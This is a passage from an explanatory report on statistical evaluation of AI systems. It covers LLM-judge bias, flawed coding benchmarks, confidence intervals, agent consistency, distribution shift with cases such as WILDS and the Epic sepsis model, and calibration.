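Take a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets a score of 65%, while a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 87.5%. The grader flatters the weaker model, penalises the stronger one and shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 22.5. To correct the scores, people grade a sample of the same answers, estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from it, and solve the equation for accuracy:

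accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is itself uncertain because the human-graded sample is limited. It can also fail when evaluators compare models, since a grader may judge one model's style of answer more strictly than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one calibration sample for several models without a specific justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

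Kelly and colleagues checked how often their grader rejected answers it should have accepted. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 58,752 answers from 18 other models, and Claude Fable 5.2, from a different company, reviewed a sample of the answers Gemini had rejected. From this review, Kelly and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the rejected answers, or roughly 0.3% of all answers, were correct or defensible. They did not estimate how many wrong answers passed, because the review did not cover answers Gemini had accepted.

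Programming benchmarks usually grade code by running tests on it, but the tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject correct code. Others check too little and let incomplete code pass. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

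OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that an older model often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other problems, so the 59.4% rate may not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

### The estimate and its interval

Suppose the screener finds 18 of 20 melanomas in a test. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but a screener with a true sensitivity of 75% would do at least as well in about one test in eleven. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If evaluators ran many such tests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

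| Result in the invented example | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 melanomas found | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 melanomas found | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 78 of 80 found, clinic cameras | 97.5% | 91% to 99% |
| 12 of 20 found, phones | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 9,405 of 9,900 healthy people cleared | 95% | 94.6% to 95.4% |

The test of 10,000 people measures specificity to within half a percentage point but sensitivity only to within about six, because it includes so few melanomas. It is still large enough to show that the system performs worse with phones than with clinic cameras. The intervals for the two do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

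Evaluators can estimate in advance how many cases they need:

cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the expected result, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 points requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 melanomas. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many means screening about 38,500 people. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers.

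A system that makes no mistakes on a test set can still make them in deployment. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent cases right in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean run of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after a clean run is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A release rule based only on the measured error rate does not account for this uncertainty.

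These formulas assume independent cases. Five photographs of each of 77 melanomas contain less information than single photographs of 385 different melanomas, because a melanoma that is hard to recognise in one photograph is probably hard to recognise in the others. Evaluators can allow for this by treating each patient as a single unit when they calculate the interval, as Kelly and colleagues do with groups of related questions.

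### Two meanings of a benchmark score

For language models, the right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

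Two language models can each have an accuracy of 70% on a 100-question test but differ in consistency. An erratic model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, while a fixed model always answers the same 70 correctly and the same 30 wrongly. One run measures the fixed model's benchmark accuracy exactly, because repeating the test would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy, across all questions of the same kind, is still uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, because another 100 questions might be easier or harder for it. Running each question five times would reduce the uncertainty about the erratic model's generalized accuracy from 9 points to 4, but only new questions would reduce it for the fixed model.

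A common method is to average a model's scores on the test questions and calculate the uncertainty from how much the scores vary between questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar questions, but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test questions themselves. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even though the evidence does not establish which would do better on similar questions.

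Keller and colleagues also tested a method that other fields have long used, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method estimates the abilities and difficulties together, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of the simpler methods, but its intervals were narrower.

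Mixed models also show patterns that an average hides. The question difficulties estimated with these models for GPQA-Diamond had little relation to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83%. They tended to be consistently right or wrong on a given question in the task that uses simple tables, but more often gave different answers to the same question in the task on logical arguments.

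The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check, according to NIST. But any estimate of generalized accuracy, with or without a mixed model, also depends on the assumption that the benchmark's questions represent a wider population. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random from a defined population, and no calculation on the finished benchmark can correct for this.

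### One run or many

The erratic model and the fixed one are both 70% accurate, and the difference between them matters most when people use a system repeatedly. The erratic model almost always passes a task at least once in five attempts, but it passes all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The fixed model passes the same 70% of tasks every time.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a model that consistently fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because users can identify those tasks and take precautions. But random failures can be reduced by repeating the task. If both models were 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions, taking the majority of five answers would raise the accuracy of the model that fails at random to about 84%, while the other would stay at 70%. Repetition only helps if it costs little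 and a failed attempt does no harm, as when an agent drafts a reply but not when it issues a refund.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how consistent agents are, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks five times each. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words, but the results still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

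One study of AI agents used twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve the same actions and use similar resources. Robustness covers how well an agent handles tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

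Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, which averages the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Part of this lag may come from how the researchers built the score. Robustness made up a third of the average, and most agents were already close to the maximum on it, so that third had little room to rise. An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scored higher on consistency than ten of the other 14. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and did not include the models released in the second half of 2026.

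Kelly and colleagues tested those newer models on single questions instead of long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. It had an estimated 92.4% chance of getting all 16 attempts in a group right (four attempts at each of four related questions). If its errors had been random, that chance would have been about 70%, so the model mostly failed the same questions each time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

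Reliability can also improve quickly between versions. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the 16-attempt score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. Some of the larger rise in the 16-attempt score is arithmetic, since a small drop in the error rate has a large effect over 16 attempts. The questions are harder for models than ordinary simple ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed.

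*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that trace faults to their causes, found that a better model mainly improved reliability. Moving from OpenAI's weaker Luna model to its stronger Sol model raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved on some attempts and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reliability lags behind capability. The relationship seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure reliability.

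Agents are still very inconsistent on longer tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. The most accurate system is not always the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

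A single run can also rank systems in the wrong order. With the Luna model, one agent in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases in three passes, while a competing agent stayed between 66% and 71%. Results varied less in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well language models operate particle physics software. It repeated its 31 tasks five times with ten systems, and 82.5% of the individual results never changed. But one system's total still varied by three tasks between runs, enough to reverse the order of systems only one or two tasks apart.

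## How accuracy changes when the inputs change

A confidence interval describes only the population that the evaluators sampled. If clinics use the screener on other patients or with other cameras, its true accuracy there can lie far outside the interval. Researchers call a difference between the test data and the data a system receives in use a distribution shift. How far an old test result still applies depends on what has changed.

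### Inputs, prevalence, and the link between them

Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its correct answer. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that photograph together with that answer, and f(x) is the system's output. Narrow accuracy is an average over all such pairs:

accuracy = Σ P(x, y) × [f(x) = y]

The bracket is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Even if the system f stays the same after release, P(x, y) may change. It splits in two ways:

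P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes how common each kind of photograph is, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given photograph shows melanoma. P(y) is the prevalence of melanoma, and P(x | y) describes what photographs of people with or without melanoma look like.

If only the mix of inputs P(x) changes, the accuracy measured in the old test still holds for each kind of input, and evaluators can reweight the results to match the new mix. In the invented example, the screener found 97.5% of the melanomas photographed with clinic cameras and 60% of those photographed with phones. If half of the melanomas were photographed with phones instead of a fifth, its expected sensitivity would be 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 79%. This estimate is uncertain because the phone result is based on only 20 photographs. Reweighting also cannot show how accurate the screener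 would be with a camera that the old test did not include.

If only the prevalence P(y) changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and evaluators can recompute precision and narrow accuracy, as they do for a test set with extra melanomas. But the screener's probabilities no longer apply. A photograph with a 2% chance of melanoma when prevalence is 1% has about a 34% chance when prevalence is 20%.

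The correct answer for the same photograph can also change, as it would if dermatologists revised the criteria for distinguishing melanoma from harmless growths. The old score would then measure accuracy under the outdated criteria, but experts could relabel the old photographs and grade the outputs again.

People often notice that inputs have changed without knowing what kind of change has occurred. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database fault may have replaced active listeners' counts with zeros, and nobody's behaviour has changed.

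The researchers simulated both causes and used reweighted old cases to estimate the model's F1. When people listened less, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that F1 had not changed. When the fault had wiped the counts of half the users, reweighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by 0.09. Reweighting did worse in this case because a recorded zero no longer meant the same thing as in the old data.

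Differences in inputs also make comparisons between systems unreliable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California have filed on how often the automated driving disengages. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and conditions, so a low disengagement rate may reflect easy roads.

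### A referral clinic and a new camera

The usual measures change in different ways under two variations of the invented example. In the first, a referral clinic uses the screener on people whom a doctor already suspects of having melanoma, and 20% of them have it. In the second, the original clinics buy a new camera, and the screener's sensitivity falls to 70%. All counts are per 10,000 people.

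| | Original clinics | Referral clinic | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Melanomas found | 90 | 1,800 | 70 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 200 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 81.8% | 12.4% |
| Narrow accuracy | 94.95% | 94.00% | 94.75% |

At the referral clinic, precision rises from 15% to 82% even though the screener is no better at telling melanoma from harmless moles. The calculation assumes that specificity stays the same, which is doubtful because doctors refer harmless moles that look like melanoma, and the screener is also most likely to mistake those for melanoma. If specificity fell to 80%, the clinic would get 1,600 false alarms and precision would be 53%.

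With the new camera, the screener misses three times as many melanomas, but narrow accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. A test on 10,000 people measures narrow accuracy to within about 0.4 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The same test would detect the fall in sensitivity, because the 95% intervals for finding 90 and 70 of 100 melanomas do not overlap. Neither reweighting nor correcting for prevalence could have predicted this fall from old photographs, because the new camera changed how melanomas appear in the images. Measuring the effect requires labelled photographs from that camera.

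### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of cases, so a small group has little effect on it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, whatever its size. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of an attribute and a correct answer, such as "phone photograph, melanoma".

The screener's images fall into four groups, according to the kind of camera used and whether the image shows melanoma. If its specificity is 95% with either camera, its accuracy is 95% in both groups without melanoma, 97.5% for melanomas photographed with clinic cameras and 60% for melanomas photographed with phones. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 60%, while its average accuracy across all images is 94.95%. If the screener missed all 20 melanomas photographed with phones, the average would still be 94.83%.

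Real systems have gaps of this size. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the data change as they might in use, for example between hospitals, regions, users or years. They trained standard models on each dataset and compared the results with a baseline without that change. Five of the ten comparisons are below.

| Task | Shift | Baseline | Under the shift |
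|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A hospital not in training | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Recognising land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | User at the 10th percentile instead of the average | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing method and class names in code | Projects not in training | 75.4% | 67.9% |

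The choice of baseline matters because new cases may be harder. In one WILDS dataset, models find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and the heads are harder for any model to pick out in regions where farmers grow wheat more densely. To account for such differences, Koh and colleagues trained a second model, where they could, on data that included the new conditions and tested both models on the same new cases. They did this for the satellite images but not for the tissue slides, so part of the 23-point drop between hospitals could in principle reflect harder slides.

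Koh and colleagues also chose the datasets because performance dropped on them. They left out others where it barely dropped, such as recognising objects from cars in different places and judging the sentiment of reviews across product categories. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do. The researchers also tried three training methods meant to cope with shifts. Apart from an improvement on toxic comments, these mostly did no better than standard training and sometimes did much worse.

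Worst-group accuracy can mislead because the smallest groups give the noisiest estimates. If a system's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and each group is tested on 20 cases, the chance that it scores 80% or less in at least one group is about three in four. The evaluator would then report that the system performs worse in that group, even though its true accuracy is the same in all ten.

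Tuning pushes the error the other way, making accuracy look higher than it is. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two validation cases. The researchers chose among many versions of a model by average accuracy across groups, and the chosen versions did considerably worse on the test data. The same inflation occurs when developers keep the best of 20 screeners, but it is extreme with two cases because a version that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

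### Cues that hold only in the training data

A model can fail on a subgroup because it learned to rely on the wrong feature. In another invented case, doctors lay a ruler next to 90% of the melanomas they photograph and 10% of the harmless moles. A model that flags every photograph containing a ruler, and no others, would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Testing it on more of the same doctors' photographs would give the same figures. At a clinic where nurses photograph every mole with a ruler, the model would flag every mole, and at a clinic that doesn't use rulers it would flag none.

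Researchers call the ruler a spurious cue. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the idea formally by dividing the input into two parts. The part that matters (the mole) has the same relation to the answer in training and in use, while the relation between the spurious part (the ruler) and the answer changes.

Models can rely on cues such as an image's background even when the task is easy to learn without them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) found this in simple classifiers and traced it to two kinds of imbalance that a cue creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. A high score on an easy task is therefore no evidence that a model ignored the background.

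Measuring accuracy separately for each group of inputs can reveal that a model relies on a cue. A model that uses rulers in photographs as the sign of melanoma gets every melanoma without a ruler wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. But to measure this, someone has to suspect that the model relies on rulers and record which photographs contain one.

Training against known misleading cues also has a drawback, because it can lower accuracy on inputs without them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on increasing numbers of examples with misleading cues. Both became more accurate on misleading images, including those with kinds of cue the fine-tuning had not covered, but less accurate on images without such cues. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on how often users send misleading images.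 Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Accuracy on the line

A developer choosing between models would like to know whether the one that does best on old data will also do best on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and graded each on test data like its training data and on test data from a different source. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line:

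Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. The slope a and intercept b depend on the pair of datasets.

R², a common measure of fit, is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a re-created set of small everyday photographs and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 for models first trained on a large general image collection and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

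Such a line is little help in predicting a model's accuracy on new data until someone has tested several models on that data, because a and b are unknown before then. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data than on the old, often much lower. Where the pattern holds, an old test set can be used to rank models for a new setting, but not to show that any of them is accurate enough for it.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, the most troubling of which was medical. On the tissue slides that WILDS also uses, models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals seen in training scored from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Since some models reached 95%, the new hospital's slides cannot be inherently much harder. The researchers attributed the shift largely to differences in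 how hospitals stain and scan tissue.

Later work found more exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Teney and colleagues in which a more varied selection of models broke the linear pattern on some real datasets. They also argue that averaging over unlike cases can produce the pattern.

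In an invented example, a new clinic has 100 melanomas, 60 of one kind and 40 of another. The current screener finds 36 of the 60 and 20 of the 40, or 56 in all. An update that does better on the old test set finds 33 of the 60 and 32 of the 40, or 65 in all. Accuracy has risen on both the old test set and the new clinic's cases, but most of the clinic's melanoma patients have the first kind, which the update is slightly less likely to find.

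To search for such cases in existing benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which of the new examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the new examples on which models with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy. For chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 of them.

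They found the same in text. They trained 710 language models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, on a benchmark of toxic comments and found a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. These models are several generations older than those in use in 2026. Current models learn from much of the public internet, so it is often hard to say which inputs are new to them.

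An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate sets of models for the search and for the final measurement. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases had a weak one, so neither general difficulty nor bad labels explain the result. The search also found little in one dataset of drawings and photographs, where the largest subset with a negative correlation was 6% of the cases.

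It is less clear how a hospital could use the finding. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain class of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% overall. That difference is too small for a doctor to predict which patients a better-scoring model would fail on.

### The Epic sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-known example of a medical system that performed worse outside its developer's tests is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis.

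Both the patients and the reference labels changed in this case, though it is often described as a model failing on new patients. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically useful, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The drop in AUC from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both new patients and a new definition, and the effect of each cannot be determined from the AUCs alone.

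*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in later external tests of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the role of the hospital. It tested both the original model and its successor on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study used the same definition of sepsis at each system, so that spread has to come from differences between the hospitals, their patients and their records.

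Epic substantially changed its sepsis model for the second version. Wong and colleagues list the first version's use of antibiotic orders as one of its likely weaknesses, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version as trained at each hospital on a clinical definition of sepsis. The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems, but its results still varied. The thresholds in the table are the scores at which the second version detected 60% of sepsis cases.

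| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Prevalence among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The rule that sensitivity and specificity carry over when prevalence changes did not hold between MetroHealth and Michigan. If the two had differed only in prevalence, Michigan's precision would have been about 39%. The measured figure was 13%, because specificity was much lower there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on sepsis present at admission than on sepsis that develops in hospital, and that Michigan's patients are more complex. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and probably far fewer.

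Even the new version's figures may overstate its accuracy. The study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition also requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

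### Adding one change at a time

The sepsis studies compared whole hospitals, which differ in many ways at once, whereas a study of positioning in mines added changes in stages. Satellite signals do not reach underground, but ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, and a phone can record the pattern. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise places in a historic silver mine in Germany from up to 14 seconds of magnetic readings. The networks chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a place with a walking direction. They measured precision averaged over the classes, so that each class counted equally.

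The protocol's first stage uses the usual random split, in which training and test data come from the same recordings. The second tests the networks on a phone that supplied no training data. The third tests them on a person who supplied none, again with an unfamiliar phone. For the fourth, the researchers returned after 34 months, and the same person carried a phone that had not existed during training. They trained matching versions of 112 network set-ups for the first three stages and did not retrain any for the fourth.

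| Stage | New to the model | Median precision | Drop from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.992 | |
| Device | Phone | 0.797 | 0.195 |
| Person | Phone and person | 0.532 | 0.265 |
| Time | Phone, person and 34 months | 0.343 | 0.189 |

The researchers repeated some of the stages at a second mine, a former uranium mine, with similar results. The best network scored 0.999 on the random split, 0.826 with a new phone and 0.611 with a new person.

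Part of the first drop, from 0.992 to 0.797, comes from removing leakage between the training and test data rather than from the phone. Platte and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows, and with their preferred settings, neighbouring windows shared 699 of their 700 readings. A random split then puts near copies of most test windows into the training data, the same leakage that inflates scores on medical image collections. The researchers therefore treat the random-split result only as an upper limit.

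The last drop needs similar care because the 0.343 covers only the 42 of the 95 classes that were still accessible on the return visit. For networks that used the three components of the magnetic field, precision fell from 0.656 at the person stage to 0.187 on the return visit when scored on all 95 classes, an apparent loss of 47 percentage points. Half of that loss arises because each inaccessible class counts as zero. On the accessible classes, precision was 0.422. The remaining loss of 23 points is an upper limit for real change in the magnetic patterns, since the markers had gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions, and errors in those positions could also have lowered precision.

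Precision on the accessible classes excludes predictions that wrongly place the walker in an inaccessible part of the mine. One type of input gave a precision of 0.355 on the accessible classes, about as good as several others, but the networks using it made such errors 41% of the time. The protocol therefore reports the share of these predictions separately.

The results also don't follow the pattern of accuracy on the line. Among the 96 set-ups that learned anything useful, a set-up's rank on the random split had essentially no relation to its rank with a new phone or a new person, though the rankings at those two later stages agreed closely. Most of these set-ups scored above 0.95 on the random split, which leaves little room for a trend to appear, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models over a much wider range of accuracy.

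A spurious cue seems to be one reason for the reshuffling. In the uranium mine, adding the phone's orientation to the three field components raised median precision by 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. The way someone holds a phone probably helps a network recognise the recording instead of the place.

Platte and colleagues also trained the same set-ups repeatedly, because a user gets one trained network, not the average of many. One set-up had a mean precision of 0.325, far above the chance level of about 0.01, but 34 of its 77 training runs produced networks that named the same class every time. The protocol therefore judges a set-up by its 5th percentile over repeated runs, which has to exceed chance by a chosen factor. With a factor of ten, their main candidate passed even the 34-month stage, scoring 0.392 where 0.238 was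 required. At that score, about six in ten of the network's answers would still be wrong, so the bar is low for someone relying on it when lost in a mine.

The evidence on people is limited, with only two per mine, and the return visit consisted of two walks. In the uranium mine, each person always carried the same phones, so the effects of phone and person can't be fully separated. Other evaluations can reuse the order of the stages more easily than the numbers. The melanoma screener's developers could hold out photographs from one camera model, then from a whole clinic as well, and finally test the unchanged system on photographs from a later year. If sensitivity dropped at the camera stage, they would need more photographs from other cameras, while if it dropped only in the later year, they would need to retest the system regularly.

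## Confidence scores and withholding doubtful answers

Even when the inputs have not changed, a system with 95% accuracy is wrong in one of every 20 outputs, and a doctor cannot tell from that figure which ones are wrong. A confidence score, the probability a system gives that its output is correct, can help identify them. The European Commission's expert group asked for this kind of indication. If the scores are good, the system can also abstain, which means withholding its most doubtful answers or passing those cases to someone else.

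### Calibration and its measures

A system is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Among all outputs with confidence p, a share p must be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

For example, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To check this, evaluators sort the outputs of a test into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, the points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident system lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

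ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a system names the skin condition in each of 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right. Its answers fall into four groups of 400, 400, 100 and 100, with accuracies of 99%, 97%, 70% and 46%. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence scores to the same answers. Here the Brier score and AUC measure how well the confidence scores predict which answers are right, rather than which people have a disease.

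| Confidence given to the four groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 99%, 97%, 70%, 46% | 0 | 0.061 | 0.89 |
| 99%, 98%, 90%, 80% | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.89 |

A system that gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 100 errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUC alongside ECE for this reason. The overconfident scores in the last row have the worst ECE, but a doctor who used them to pick the 200 most doubtful answers would find 84 of the 100 errors, as many as with the calibrated scores in the row above.

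The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy, so it is zero for a system that always gives the same confidence score. The last part depends only on the overall accuracy.

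ECE can also be too low or too high. If half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and 71% accuracy, and the other half have 89% confidence and 99% accuracy, the gaps cancel out and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. In small tests, ECE tends to be too high. A perfectly calibrated system that always gives 90% confidence would, on average, show an ECE of about 0.05 on 20 cases by chance. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), this bias is worse for well-calibrated models, which makes improvements hard to measure.

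### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks of 2017 were overconfident, while a small network of an older design was not. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can improve its score further only by raising its confidence. They recommend temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence without retraining the network.

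A network that chooses among several answers first computes a raw score z for each, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the top answer gets a probability of 94%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that to 74%. The answers stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

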